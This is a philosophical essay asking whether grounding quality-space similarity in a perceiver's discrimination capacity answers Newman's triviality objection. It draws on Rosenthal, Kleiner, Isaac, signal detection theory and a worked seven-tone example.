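# Discrimination Capacity as the Basis of Quality-Space Similarity, and Whether It Answers the Triviality Objection

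## Mental qualities, quality spaces and the charge of emptiness

Quality-space theory is an account of sensory qualities in the philosophy of mind. A mental quality is the property of a perceptual state that makes it, for example, a sensing of red or of the smell of coffee. According to the theory, each mental quality is the quality it is because of its position in a quality space, which is an ordering of qualities by similarity and difference. The triviality objection, which goes back to the 1920s, is that the theory risks having no content. Given enough items, one can define a relation that arranges them in any pattern, so the bare claim that qualities stand in some relation with the pattern of a colour space is almost trivially true. One reply is to restrict the relation to similarity based on what a perceiver can tell apart.

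Colour is the usual example. Orange lies between red and yellow, in that the shortest series of small steps in hue from red to yellow passes through it. Young, Keller and Rosenthal (2014), in *Quality-space theory in olfaction*, describe seeing red as being in a state more like seeing orange than like seeing blue or green. Hue alone does not separate pink from crimson, so the space also needs dimensions for saturation (how vivid a colour is) and brightness. Every shade that a person can discriminate then has its own position, which identifies it. Rust, for example, is the colour slightly redder, darker and less vivid than orange. The physics of light does not determine these positions, since different mixtures of wavelengths can look exactly alike, and Young and colleagues give such mixtures the same position. They build a space of perceptible colours from tests on perceivers, then infer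 a matching space of mental qualities as the best explanation of how the perceivers were able to do the tests.

The view is appealing because it lets philosophers say something informative about qualities. Some have held that this is impossible, and that a writer can only point to an experience readers must have for themselves. Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, argues that qualities are hard to describe only when taken one at a time. The relations among them are easy to describe, and he sees no reason to think a relational description is inferior. He finds this idea already in Wilfrid Sellars and W. V. Quine.

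Identifying a quality by its place in a quality space works only if no two places are interchangeable. If colour space had an axis of symmetry, swapping the shades on one side for those on the other would leave every similarity unchanged, and a description by place would fit two shades equally well. Rosenthal accepts that the paired shades would then count as one quality, so the space would in effect fold over on itself. Young and colleagues think no such case arises, because the space of every known sense is asymmetrical. They argue that this is true even of the greys, since the lightest grey in a scene tends to look pure white. They admit that nobody has done the detailed work for many other perceptible properties, so outside the well-mapped cases the asymmetry is expected but not yet shown.

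Rosenthal (2023), in *Qualities and Consciousness*, takes a "divide-and-conquer" approach that separates which quality a state has from whether the state is conscious. Quality-space theory explains the first, and higher-order thought theory explains the second. On the latter theory, a state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought that she is in it. A person can therefore sense red without being aware of doing so. Part of his evidence is an experiment by Liam Norman and colleagues, who hid a coloured surface from awareness by presenting a second one (a mask). The hidden surface primed responses to the mask when the two matched in surface colour, but not when they matched in the light they physically reflected. Rosenthal concludes that the hidden surface produced an unconscious state with a colour quality. Critics reply that such a state is only brain processing and not mental.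 He answers that if brain processing without qualities can explain unconscious discrimination, it can explain conscious discrimination too, and qualities would then have no role.

### The theorem behind the objection

The triviality objection began as a criticism of Bertrand Russell. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell held that all we know of the unperceived world is its structure. The mathematician Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that we would then know next to nothing about it. He started with an exact definition of sameness of structure. A set A with a relation R has the same structure as a set B with a relation S if the members of A can be paired one to one with those of B so that R holds between members of A exactly when S holds between their partners. He illustrated this with a group of people, some of whom know each other. A drawing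 with a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two acquaintances has the same structure as the group, although being joined by a line has nothing else in common with being acquainted.

It follows that any collection with as many members as a given structure can have that structure. The proof takes two lines. Let the structure have domain D and relation R, and let C be any collection of the same size. Pair the members of D with those of C by a one-to-one map *f*, and define a new relation on C:

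R′ = { (*f*(x), *f*(y)) : (x, y) ∈ R }

C under R′ has the same structure as D under R, because R′ holds between members of C exactly when R holds between the corresponding members of D. The proof is short because modern logic treats a relation as a set of ordered pairs (or longer sequences), and such a set exists whenever its members do.

Three shades are enough to illustrate the triviality objection. The relation "next to in hue" holds between red and orange and between orange and yellow, in both directions, but not between red and yellow. We can copy this structure by pairing red with a teaspoon, orange with the Eiffel Tower and yellow with a left shoe, then defining a relation by listing the pairs in which it holds: teaspoon and tower, tower and shoe, and the same two pairs reversed. The tower then lies between the teaspoon and the shoe in the same structural sense in which orange lies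 between red and yellow. We can copy degrees of similarity too. If red and orange are one unit apart, orange and yellow one unit, and red and yellow two, we can assign the same three numbers to the objects. The same method works for a colour space with a million positions, given a million objects.

The construction works on the shades themselves, so it matters even to a theorist of colour who is untroubled that teaspoons can imitate colours. A relation that holds in both directions between red and orange and between red and yellow, but not between orange and yellow, puts red in the middle. Exactly three relations on the three shades have this pattern, one for each shade that can be in the middle, and their structure is identical. So the statement "there is a relation under which these shades form a row of three" does not put orange between red and yellow. Quality-space theory was supposed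 to identify a shade by its place, but that place depends entirely on which relation one has in mind.

The obvious objection is that a relation made up from a list is not real. Newman took this seriously. He calls a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, and the list about the teaspoon fits that description. If only real relations count, the two-line proof fails, but real relations are almost as easy to find. In Newman's example, four events are named *a*, α, β and γ, and he wants a relation that links *a* to each of the others and leaves the others unlinked. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" does this, and it is not fictitious in his sense. If we call the tower α, the teaspoon *a* and the shoe *b*, the same relation puts the tower in the middle.

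A defender of structure then has to distinguish important relations from trivial ones. Newman thought this hopeless in Russell's case, because Russell allowed himself to know only which things a relation holds between, and that gives no basis for comparing the importance of two relations. The difficulty comes partly from Russell's own restriction, which a theorist of colour perception does not share. Such a theorist can say more about the relation than its pattern. Newman left room for this when he wrote that statements about structure are informative if they concern the structure set up by "a given, definite, relation". He also set two conditions for restricting the relations to a favoured class. Logic alone must not guarantee that the class contains a relation for every pattern, and there must be evidence that some patterns are in fact unrealised.

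### The problem in consciousness science

Kleiner (2024), in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, carries the argument over to research on conscious experience. Many researchers there now describe experience by means of mathematical spaces, under names such as quality spaces, qualia spaces, Q-spaces and perceptual spaces. Kleiner reduces their proposals to a single form of claim, "the structure of conscious experience is E", where E consists of a domain C and a relation R, and asks what has to hold for such a claim to be true. In the proposals that spell out their conditions he finds two:

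- (C1) The members of C are phenomenal properties of conscious experiences, that is, properties of what an experience is like for the one who has it.
- (C2) The relation R, as E specifies it, exists.

C1 has some content, since it excludes teaspoons, but C2 constrains only the size of the domain, because by the theorem a relation with the required pattern exists whenever C has the right number of members. The whole claim therefore amounts to a count of phenomenal properties. Kleiner applies this point to a metric space of colours, in which each pair of colour qualities is assigned a number for its degree of similarity. Formally, the space is a set of triples, each made up of two qualities and a number. C2 requires only that this set exist, which it does whatever anyone's experience is like.

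C1 and C2 admit structures that no colour scientist would accept. The smell of coffee, a toothache and the sound of middle C satisfy C1 because they are three phenomenal properties, and a list of pairs with the toothache in the middle satisfies C2. By these conditions, the three have the same structure as red, orange and yellow. Kleiner draws the consequence for both common versions of structuralism about experience. Some structuralists hold that there is nothing to experience except its structure, others that structure is all we can know of it. If structural claims only give the number of qualities, the first group must hold that there is nothing to experience except that number, and the second that the number is all we can know of it. Kleiner says his argument applies equally to qualia, qualities or phenomenal distinctions. It does not depend on the qualities being conscious, so Rosenthal's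 separation of quality from consciousness does not avoid it.

Chalmers (2012), in *Phenomenal Structuralism*, reaches a version of the triviality problem in a different way. He represents a colour experience by three numbers between −1 and 1, which give its positions on red–green, yellow–blue and brightness axes. If any function from experiences to such numbers counts as an axis, then any set of experiences no larger than the set of real numbers fits into the colour space. So the account needs a restriction on what counts as an axis, and Chalmers suggests that the axes might have to correspond to natural or fundamental aspects of experience.

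A theorist who adds a restriction can say that an axis measures phenomenal redness. This picks out the right space, but phenomenal redness is, as Chalmers observes, not a structural notion, and the theory is meant to explain qualities like redness by their relations. If the theorist says only that the axes are colour axes of some sort, this settles too little, because pure red and pure blue can each have the co-ordinates (1, 0, 1), depending on which axis comes first. Chalmers thinks that related problems will always arise, and that no amount of structural information would tell a person who has never seen colours what seeing red is like. Even without that larger claim, a good answer to the triviality objection must specify the relation without using the qualities that the relation is meant to explain.

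The problem is easy to overlook with human subjects, because a researcher can point to the relation she means. She can show someone three colour chips and say that she means the relation in which this chip is closer to that one than to the other. Kleiner grants that such pointing rescues structural claims about human experience, but it depends on a good deal of shared language. He cites Wittgenstein's remark that "that is sepia" explains the word only to somebody who already knows that it is a word for a colour. Pointing fails with other systems because animals have no suitable language, and large language models (AI systems that learn from text to produce text) do not, he says, use language as we do. For these systems, a researcher can only specify the structure in the abstract, and the theorem applies fully to abstract specifications.

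Kleiner's main example is integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. Its algorithm takes a mathematical description of a system and its present state and produces an elaborate structure, which the theory takes to be the structure of the system's experience at that moment. The theory does not translate this structure into experiential terms, so under conditions C1 and C2 the result is again a count. Kleiner also lists Rosenthal's combination of quality spaces with higher-order thoughts among the theories at risk because they describe the structure of experience and are meant to apply beyond humans.

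His half-sentence on language models needs more detail. A model might produce the sentence "orange is more like red than like green" because some relation among its internal states orders the colors that way, or because people wrote such sentences in the text it learned from. We can't tell which from the sentence alone. For animals, the conclusion that only an abstract specification remains seems premature. Nobody can ask a pigeon which relation it has in mind, but a trainer can find out which stimuli it responds to differently, and Rosenthal considers it an advantage of his method that it works on creatures without language.

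### Fixing the relation by what a system can tell apart

Kleiner proposes strengthening C2 by requiring a property of experience that survives or disappears under the same changes as R. Rosenthal's method of building a quality space offers another remedy, although he has a different reason for using it. He distrusts introspective judgments of similarity and wants an objective replacement. An experimenter presents stimuli to an individual, finds which ones it can tell apart, down to the just noticeable differences (the smallest it can detect), and arranges the stimuli accordingly. The individual must be in states with different mental qualities to discriminate two stimuli, so a map of the discriminable stimuli is also a map of the qualities the individual uses to discriminate them.

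As a reply to the triviality objection, the proposal changes the logical form of the structural claim. The empty version is "there is some relation R under which these qualities have structure W". The proposal replaces this with "under D, these qualities have structure W", where D is the relation that the system's own capacity to discriminate realises. The system's causal workings, not the logician's choice, determine which relation D is, so the new claim can be false. Anyone can still write down a list that puts red between orange and yellow, but that does not produce a perceiver whose successes and failures at telling colours apart fit that arrangement, and only experiments can show whether such a perceiver exists.

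The proposal also seems to avoid the trap about restrictions, since "stimulus", "response" and "difference" do not name phenomenal redness, and an experimenter can apply them to a system with which she shares no language. It is less clear that the proposal meets Newman's requirement, because "what the system can tell apart" might cover many relations, one for each combination of a kind of response the experimenter counts and a part of the system where she records it. If these relations include one for every pattern, the claim is as empty as before.

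## What it is to tell two stimuli apart

Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to perceptual responses, has standard ways of measuring what a perceiver can tell apart. In a forced-choice test of pitch, the experimenter plays two tones in turn and asks which was higher. The listener has to choose even if she hears no difference, and by guessing she would be right half the time. As the difference in pitch grows, her success rate rises gradually from 50% towards 100%. The experimenter picks a rate, often 75%, and counts the listener as able to tell the tones apart once she reaches it. The smallest difference at which she reaches that rate is her threshold, or just noticeable difference (JND).

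The LibreTexts textbook page *Just Noticeable Difference* gives the usual rate as 50%. That rate would be useless in the test above, because guessing achieves it, but it suits a test in which the listener says whether she noticed a difference. But in such a test, a listener who says "different" at the slightest suspicion will seem to have smaller JNDs than a cautious listener whose hearing is just as good.

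Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell stimuli apart from the willingness to give a certain answer. Suppose that the experimenter plays one tone per trial, either a low one or a high one, and the listener says which it was. Let H be the proportion of high tones that she calls high and F the proportion of low tones that she calls high. Her sensitivity index is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal (bell-shaped) curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. A listener who calls 84% of the high tones and 50% of the low tones high has a d′ of 1. So does a listener who calls 50% of the high tones and 16% of the low tones high. The second listener says "high" half as often, but she is equally good at telling the tones apart. If H equals F, d′ is zero and the listener cannot tell them apart at all.

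The theory assumes that the internal response to a tone varies from one presentation to the next. Responses to the low tone and the high tone each form a bell curve, and d′ is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. Thurstone (1927), in *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, had already proposed using the spread of internal responses as a unit for psychology. He pointed out that nobody can observe this spread directly, because every recorded judgement combines the variation from at least two responses. In the forced-choice test, a listener with no bias towards either answer is right on a proportion Φ(d′/√2) of trials, where Φ is the inverse of z, so a d′ of 1 corresponds to 76% correct.

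No point on this smooth curve marks where an individual begins to tell the two stimuli apart. Rosenthal considers the objection that JNDs therefore do not exist. He replies that he makes no claim about how large a physical difference a JND must be, and needs only that an individual indicates, on a statistical basis, that two stimuli differ, and would stop doing so if they were physically any closer. This reply is reasonable, but the experimenter must still choose the success rate that counts as telling them apart.

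Discrimination differs from detection, identification and similarity rating. Detection is noticing that a stimulus is there. It reveals little about which quality the perceiver has, since someone can notice a faint smell without being able to tell it from another. Identification is recognising a stimulus as one of a known kind, and it is usually much coarser than discrimination. Ned Block, in *Just noticeable differences*, points out that people with absolute pitch can identify perhaps 100 pitches but can discriminate many thousands. Identification may also require concepts. According to Berger and Rosenthal, in *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, we perceive colours and shapes through mental qualities alone, but we also need concepts to perceive something as a dog or a moving train. Rating how similar two stimuli are requires some idea of what counts as alike, whereas discriminating them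 requires only responding to a difference.

### From a map of stimuli to a map of qualities

Rosenthal's construction has five steps. It starts from one individual at one time, because people differ in what they can discriminate and each person's ability varies from hour to hour.

1. The experimenter presents pairs of stimuli and records any response that indicates a difference. This can be a verbal report, a forced choice, a priming effect or, in an animal, a trained response.
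2. She takes one stimulus and changes it by the smallest possible physical amounts until the individual can just tell the new stimulus from the original. She does this for every way in which the stimulus can vary.
3. She repeats the search from each new stimulus and works outwards. Eventually a change produces something that the individual cannot perceive at all, as when a rising tone becomes ultrasonic, and this marks a boundary of the space.
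4. She gives each discriminable stimulus a location relative to its neighbours, and adds dimensions when the results require them. Three stimuli that are each one JND from the other two, for example, do not fit on a line, so they need a plane.
5. She infers a space of mental qualities with the same arrangement.

This procedure would take far too long to carry out in practice, but Rosenthal offers it as an account of what fixes a quality's identity. He tests stimuli rather than the qualities themselves because an experimenter can present the same stimulus again but cannot independently check that it elicits the same quality each time. He also cites experiments in which people matched colours more slowly and less accurately when matching how the colours looked to them than when matching the objects' own colours.

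The inference in step 5 depends on the premise that an individual can tell two stimuli apart only if they elicit different mental qualities. Young and colleagues first argue that, to discriminate two properties, a creature must be able to enter two different types of psychological state. They then identify mental qualities with the properties that make these states different and so make the discrimination possible. It is hard to deny that the states must differ, since a creature in exactly the same state both times could respond differently only by luck. Identifying the difference with a mental quality is a more substantial proposal. Young and colleagues support it by appeal to conscious perception, where we plainly rely on differences in quality to distinguish colours and sounds, and they extend it to unconscious perception. This argument concerns creatures that perceive and does not by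 itself extend to machines.

The premise also has to be statistical. A listener with a d′ of 1 picks the wrong tone as higher on about a quarter of forced-choice trials. According to signal detection theory, the lower tone produced the higher internal response on those trials. So a tone does not always elicit the same quality. Rosenthal accepts that mental qualities are "determined statistically and may overlap".

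Block raises a more serious difficulty, arguing that being able to discriminate two things does not prove that one's percepts of them differ. Two guitar strings can be so close in pitch that they sound the same when played separately. When they are played together, their sound waves interfere and the listener hears beats, a regular rise and fall in volume. Strings vibrating 440 and 441 times a second, for example, produce one beat per second. The listener can therefore tell that the strings differ, although each gives her the same quality of pitch. People can likewise see a difference between two colour samples that share an edge, then stop seeing it when the samples are moved slightly apart.

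A defender of the premise can rightly say that the listener hears the beating, and that a beating sound differs in quality from a steady one. But that difference is in the sound of the pair, and Rosenthal's construction needs a separate quality for each string. If the experimenter tested pitches by playing them together, she would attribute to the listener pitch qualities that the listener does not have.

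The better remedy is to present the stimuli one after the other, which rules out both beats and edges. Block himself says that special mechanisms for detecting differences tend to fail when viewing or listening conditions change, and he treats discriminations that survive such changes, including comparisons with a remembered stimulus, as better evidence about the percepts. But people distinguish far fewer colours from memory than side by side. When someone fails to tell two stimuli apart, the theorist therefore has to decide whether their memory was poor or there was only one quality.

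### Seven tones

The premise also works in only one direction. If a listener can tell two tones apart, they elicit different qualities, but if she cannot, it does not follow that they elicit the same one. An example shows why this matters. Seven tones have the values 0 to 6 on a pitch scale on which equal differences are equally easy to hear. The listener hears two at a time, in succession, and can tell them apart when their values differ by at least 2. This follows if d′ is half the difference in value and the experimenter's rate is 75%, because she is then right on 64% of trials when the tones are one unit apart, 76% when they are two apart and 86% when they are three apart. Two tones match when she cannot tell them apart at the 75% rate.

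| Tone | Tones it matches | Tones one JND away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 4 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 5 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 6 |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 5, 6 | 4 |

Matching is not transitive here, because tone 0 matches tone 1 and tone 1 matches tone 2, but tone 0 does not match tone 2. Sameness of quality, however, must be transitive. If tones 0 and 1 elicited the same quality, and so did tones 1 and 2, then tones 0 and 2 would too, and by the premise the listener could not tell them apart. The listener can tell them apart, so at least one of the matching pairs must elicit two different qualities. Neels (2021), in *Goff's Revelation Thesis and the Epistemology of Colour Discrimination*, defends the general claim that phenomenal properties can be distinct even when nobody can discriminate them. He uses it against Philip Goff's thesis that, roughly,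 having an experience reveals its nature.

Rosenthal's construction uses JNDs, which cause a different problem. The JND steps link tones 0, 2, 4 and 6 in one chain and tones 1, 3 and 5 in another, and no step connects the two chains. From these steps alone, we cannot tell whether tone 3 lies between 2 and 4 or beyond 6. Adding a tone at 0.5 would start a third chain at 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5 without connecting the first two. An experimenter could order all the tones by frequency, but then the order would come from physics, when it was supposed to come from the listener's discriminations.

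The separate chains matter because Rosenthal uses JNDs for two other purposes. First, he uses them to separate the senses. A colour and a sound remain distinguishable however we alter them physically, so they are never one JND apart and belong to different spaces. If the absence of any JND between two groups of stimuli were enough to separate senses, the odd and even tones would belong to different senses. Second, he identifies each quality as the property that enables the perceiver to discriminate a stimulus from its barely discriminable neighbours. But tones 1 and 5 have the same single neighbour, tone 3, and the listener can easily tell them apart. They share their only neighbour because the row is so short, whereas the separate chains would appear in a row of any length.

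Colours don't fall into separate chains because they vary in more than one dimension, so two JND steps taken at an angle can end anywhere within two JNDs of the starting point. But this creates a different error in the step count. A colour that matches the starting colour can be two steps from it, while a visibly different colour is only one step away.

JNDs can also be asymmetrical, as Rosenthal notes, citing Nelson Goodman's *The Structure of Appearance*. If we remove tone 2 from the row and define a JND as the step to the nearest tone that does not match, the nearest such tone going up from tone 0 is 3, but going down from tone 3 it is 1. So 3 is just noticeably different from 0, but not vice versa. Rosenthal regards such failures of symmetry as ordinary irregularities of fine measurement, for which scientists have standard corrections.

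Goodman's book also gives a better rule for deciding when qualities are the same. Two items are the same quality only if they match all the same items. The second column of the table has a different entry in each row, so by this rule all seven tones have different qualities. Tones 0 and 1 match each other, for instance, but only tone 1 matches tone 2. Goodman applied the rule to qualities themselves, but it works equally well for stimuli, where an experimenter can check the matches. The rule yields more qualities than the listener can tell apart by comparing tones directly. This is tolerable because whenever two tones differ in quality by the rule, she can discriminate some third tone from one of them but not from the other.

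Matching also restores the order of the tones. We can define the distance between two tones as the smallest number of steps from one to the other, where each step goes from a tone to one that matches it. Tones 2 and 3 are then one step apart, tones 0 and 3 are three steps apart (0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3), and tones 0 and 6 are six steps apart. These distances equal the differences in value, so tone 3 is again between tones 2 and 4. This method uses only the record of which tones the listener can tell apart, not their frequencies, because two tones match if and only if she cannot tell them apart. The problem with the two chains therefore came from counting only JND steps, and a theorist can avoid it while still relying on discrimination.

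Rosenthal's account can support this repair. He observes that a stimulus can be indiscriminable from the members of two sets that are themselves discriminable from each other, as tone 1 is from tones 0 and 2, and he says that a quality space must represent the overlap. He adapts a device from Lee's *Modeling Mental Qualities* (2021), which assigns regions instead of points to imprecise qualities, as when something in peripheral vision looks merely red and not crimson. If each tone occupies the stretch from 0.75 below its value to 0.75 above, two stretches overlap exactly when the tones match. Block's remarks on precision fit this picture. A percept that represents contrast as somewhere from 4% to 98% is very imprecise but still distinct from one that represents it as 4.1% to 98.1%.

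The repaired order still depends on the success rate and on the assumption that the tones at the two ends have different places. At a success rate of 60%, the listener could tell even adjacent tones apart, so no two tones would match and a list of discriminable pairs alone would not order them. Also, swapping 0 with 6, 1 with 5 and 2 with 4 leaves every match unchanged, so a description by matching alone fits tones 0 and 6 equally well. On Rosenthal's view of symmetrical spaces, the two tones would then share one quality. But the listener can tell them apart, so by Rosenthal's premise they elicit different qualities. He can keep both claims only if no real quality space is symmetrical.

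### Discriminating more than one is aware of

Rosenthal argues that perceptual role must determine which qualities a person has, because people discriminate more finely than they are aware of doing. He cites experiments reported in Raffman's *Vagueness and Observationality* (2011), in which people judged slightly different colours to be identical but registered the difference when they had to match them. He concludes that their conscious colour qualities had aspects they were not conscious of. Another explanation is that people apply different standards in the two tasks. A person can have an impression of difference that is too faint for her to say "different" but still use it when adjusting a match.

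Beauny, de Heering and colleagues (2020), in *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images*, give more detailed evidence. They recruited 45 students, excluded seven who did the task badly, and showed them black-and-white photographs of open country and highways for up to 15 milliseconds. In one phase, the students categorised each scene as natural or urban and then said whether they had seen nothing, had seen something but could only guess what, or had some confidence in their answer. They were right 50% of the time, which is chance, when they reported seeing nothing, 63% when they reported guessing, and 93% when they reported some confidence.

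The experimenters also asked whether the consciously identified scenes could account for the overall success rate by themselves. They assumed that performance on all the other trials was at chance, so that

overall accuracy = C × A + (1 − C) × 0.5

where C is the proportion of consciously identified scenes and A is the accuracy on them. If a student consciously identifies 20% of the scenes and is right on 70% of all trials, A has to be 150%. That is impossible, so some of the success must have come from the other trials. Beauny and colleagues turned this into a "surplus coefficient", which is above zero when conscious trials cannot explain the performance. Its median was 0.599 when they counted a trial as conscious only if the student could identify the scene. When they counted any trial on which the student saw something, it was 0.110, which did not differ significantly from zero.

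This experiment is weak evidence that mental qualities themselves are more fine-grained than awareness. The students had some information about what a picture showed when they believed they were guessing, but none when they believed that no picture had appeared. The task also required them to sort scenes into categories, not to tell two stimuli apart. Being natural or urban seems to be the sort of property that, on Berger and Rosenthal's own account, we perceive through concepts as well as qualities.

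The philosopher Ian Phillips doubts that experiments like these show unconscious perception, mainly because of the criterion problem. A person who reports seeing nothing may still have had a conscious perception that was too weak for her to call it seeing. Beauny and colleagues tried to allow for this by estimating how cautious each student was and recalculating the surplus as if everyone had used a neutral standard. The surplus was almost unchanged, at 0.623.

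*Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets* (Amerio, Michel and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem by making participants choose between two stimuli, so a cautious participant could not simply deny seeing anything. A vernier is a pair of vertical lines, one above the other, and the upper one can be shifted slightly to the left or right. On each trial, twelve participants saw two verniers, one shifted and one perfectly aligned, but did not know that one was aligned. They reported a direction for both, then chose the one whose shift had been more visible. If someone gets the direction right above chance but cannot pick out the shifted vernier, she has discriminated a shift that was no more visible to her than no shift at all.

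The results were mixed, and Amerio and colleagues found "no conclusive evidence" of perception without awareness. With unmasked verniers shown for 0.98 milliseconds, participants got the direction right 55.1% of the time and chose the shifted vernier 46.8% of the time, which fits unconscious discrimination. But they chose the shifted vernier slightly more often when they had the direction right (47.7%) than when they had it wrong (45.8%). At 1.15 milliseconds the gap was larger, 51.5% against 42.7%. The two rates should have been equal if participants were wholly unaware of the shift. When a mask followed the vernier after 16.7 milliseconds, they got the direction right 58.0% of the time and chose the shifted vernier 50.8% of the time, but the data did not settle whether the second figure was at chance. Rosenthal overstates these findings when he cites them as similar to those of Beauny and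 colleagues.

Other vernier experiments show that the visual system can use a detail that the person does not see separately. In *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli* (2026), participants viewed a stream of lines with a single shift in it. They reported its direction correctly on 70% of trials wherever it came in the stream, although they did not consciously perceive the individual elements. When the stream contained two opposite shifts, accuracy fell to 47%. *Invisibility and interpretation* (2014) describes a case where information in the visual system did not lead to discrimination. Observers saw two opposite verniers in quick succession, which fused into one. They could say which vernier was shifted to the right only 52% of the time, almost at chance, yet their visual systems kept processing both shifts for about 420 milliseconds.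 Since the observers could barely tell the two orders apart, Rosenthal's method gives little reason to assign the orders different qualities.

Rosenthal rejects the criterion problem on principle. He counts a perception as conscious only if the person takes herself to be perceiving, so he holds that a more cautious person reports fewer conscious perceptions because she has fewer. He adds that if any above-chance response counted as conscious, unconscious perception would be impossible by definition. Phillips need not accept this reply, because it assumes Rosenthal's account of consciousness. A weak experience that goes unreported would be a counterexample to that account.

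The dispute affects the interpretation of the quality space more than the space itself. If a listener tells two tones apart while believing she is guessing, the tones are discriminable whether or not she had a faint conscious impression of the difference, so a map of discriminable stimuli based on d′ is the same on either view. A map based on whether she says she noticed a difference would change with how cautious she was in answering, even if her hearing stayed the same.

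## Why a relation fixed by causes is not an arbitrary one

The case for answering the triviality objection with discrimination is a short argument:

1. Newman's theorem makes a structural claim trivial if the claim is only that some relation on a collection has a certain structure.
2. A theorist who relies on discrimination makes a claim about one particular relation, a given perceiver's matching relation.
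3. Whether that relation has the claimed structure depends on the perceiver, and an experiment can show that it does not.
4. Therefore the theorem does not make the theorist's claim trivial.

The listener in the earlier example hears seven tones, numbered 0 to 6, and cannot tell neighbouring tones apart at the 75% rate. Seven tones make 21 pairs, and each pair either matches or does not, so an experiment has 2²¹, or 2,097,152, possible outcomes. A relation puts the tones in a row if each tone has that relation to itself and to the tones next to it in the row, and to no others. Some relation does this whatever the outcome, so we learn nothing about the listener from the claim that one exists. Matching puts the tones in a row on only 2,520 of the outcomes, about one in 832, and in the order 0 to 6 on exactly one, so a theorist who predicts that order could easily have been wrong.

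### Reordering the tones

Newman's construction provides a rival to the listener's matching relation. The rival relates tones that are neighbours in the order 0, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4. It has the same abstract structure as matching, because both relations put the seven tones in a row. But the listener can tell all six neighbouring pairs apart. She correctly judges which tone is higher on 86% of trials for the four pairs that are three units apart on the pitch scale, and on 92% for the two pairs (6 and 2, 5 and 1) that are four units apart. The new order also separates all six pairs that she does confuse. Tones 0 and 1, for example, are five places apart. The rival relation therefore misdescribes what she can discriminate for 12 of the 21 pairs.

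We could make the list true of the listener by changing what reaches her ears. Suppose a box lets tone 0 through unchanged but replaces tone 1 with 5, 2 with 3, 3 with 1, 4 with 6, 5 with 4 and 6 with 2. When the experimenter sends tones 0 and 3, she hears 0 and 1 and cannot tell them apart. For the listener with the box, the reordered relation is the matching relation. A system could therefore have that relation as its own, but someone would have to build the system, which takes more than writing the list.

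The experimenter chooses the 75% rate, but this does not make the matching relation arbitrary, because the listener's hearing determines which tones she confuses at that rate. Changing the rate can produce only seven of the roughly two million possible relations, one for each largest difference, from 0 to 6 units, at which tones still match. At 99%, for example, all the tones match, but no rate produces the reordered relation.

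*The Allegory of Isomorphism* (Isaac 2019) gives a mathematical parallel. There are exactly as many fractions as whole numbers, so we can define an order on the fractions that has the structure of the whole numbers, with a first fraction, a next one and so on. The usual order of the fractions, from smaller to larger, still lacks that structure, because there is another fraction between any two fractions but no whole number between 2 and 3. Someone who asks whether fractions and whole numbers have the same order has a particular order in mind, so defining a new one does not answer the question.

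Isaac uses this parallel against Hilary Putnam's argument that every physical system implements every finite state automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a fixed list of states according to rules. Putnam divides the system's continuous behaviour into successive stages and labels them to match the machine's states. Isaac objects that Putnam stipulated this structure rather than discovering it.

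He contrasts Putnam's method with that of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s. They tried to make a cell fire by showing the cat spots of light, dark spots and random pictures, but none of these worked. Then someone pushed a slide too far into the projector, a line moved across the cat's field of view, and the cell fired. Hubel and Wiesel knew that nerves connect the eye to the cortex, so they had expected the cell to respond to some feature of the scene. They still had to find out which feature, and only those that affected the cell through those nerves were candidates.

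### From stimuli to qualities

The tones are stimuli, whereas quality-space theory is about mental qualities. Rosenthal infers that the qualities have the same arrangement as the stimuli that elicit them. If this means only that some relation among the qualities has the same pattern, Newman's theorem applies again and we learn only how many qualities there are. The theorist needs a particular relation among the qualities as well as among the stimuli.

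Isaac (2013), in *Objective Similarity and Mental Representation*, offers a way to get one. He analyses similarity by means of homomorphisms, which are maps that preserve structure. A map *h* from one collection to another is a homomorphism if, for a relation R on the first and a corresponding relation S on the second,

whenever R(x, y) holds, S(*h*(x), *h*(y)) holds too.

The mercury in a thermometer stands higher in a hotter bath, so the map from baths to mercury heights preserves their order, which makes it a homomorphism. Unlike the one-to-one maps in Newman's definition, a homomorphism can map several things to the same thing, as colour vision does with mixtures of wavelengths that look alike. But the existence of a homomorphism is just as trivial as that of a one-to-one map, since we can still define the relation S as we please.

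Isaac therefore admits only homomorphisms that causal processes induce, and he argues that this restriction solves two problems. It makes similarity non-trivial by excluding the countless maps that a logician can define but no causal process produces. It also gives similarity a direction, which representation requires. A portrait and its sitter resemble each other equally, but only the portrait represents the other. Causation provides the direction because it runs one way, as when a warm room makes the mercury in a thermometer rise but pushing the mercury up does not warm the room. Isaac defends the restriction against Goodman and Bas van Fraassen, two critics of similarity accounts, and says that psychologists already assume it when they explain successful behaviour by a similarity between mental representations and the world.

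A quality-space theorist can use the same restriction by counting two qualities as neighbours when the stimuli that usually elicit them match. With tones, for example, a listener's ears and brain determine which state each tone elicits and which tones she confuses, so nobody can choose this relation by writing a list of pairs.

Newman's relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" was also more than a mere list, but it concerned only the names of things. If we rename the Eiffel Tower, its height, weight and position stay the same. The relation "elicited by tones that she cannot tell apart" is less superficial, because the listener's responses depend on the differences between her states. If we altered her so that tone 3 elicited the state that tone 0 now elicits, she would no longer be able to tell the two tones apart. *Structural representations*, a paper on mental representation,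 relies on this kind of test to explain how structural similarity can contribute to a system's success. It uses an interventionist account of causal relevance, on which one thing is relevant to another if changing the first would change the second.

*Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* proposes a different restriction, that the system must use the structural correspondence. It points out that in many cases a clear correspondence exists but the system does not rely on it. Isaac's restriction would not exclude all such cases, because a causal process could produce an ordered set of internal states that affected nothing else the system did. Discrimination does exclude them, because a difference between two states that never affects a response does not help the perceiver tell anything apart. A relation based on discrimination is therefore both caused by the stimuli and used by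 the perceiver.

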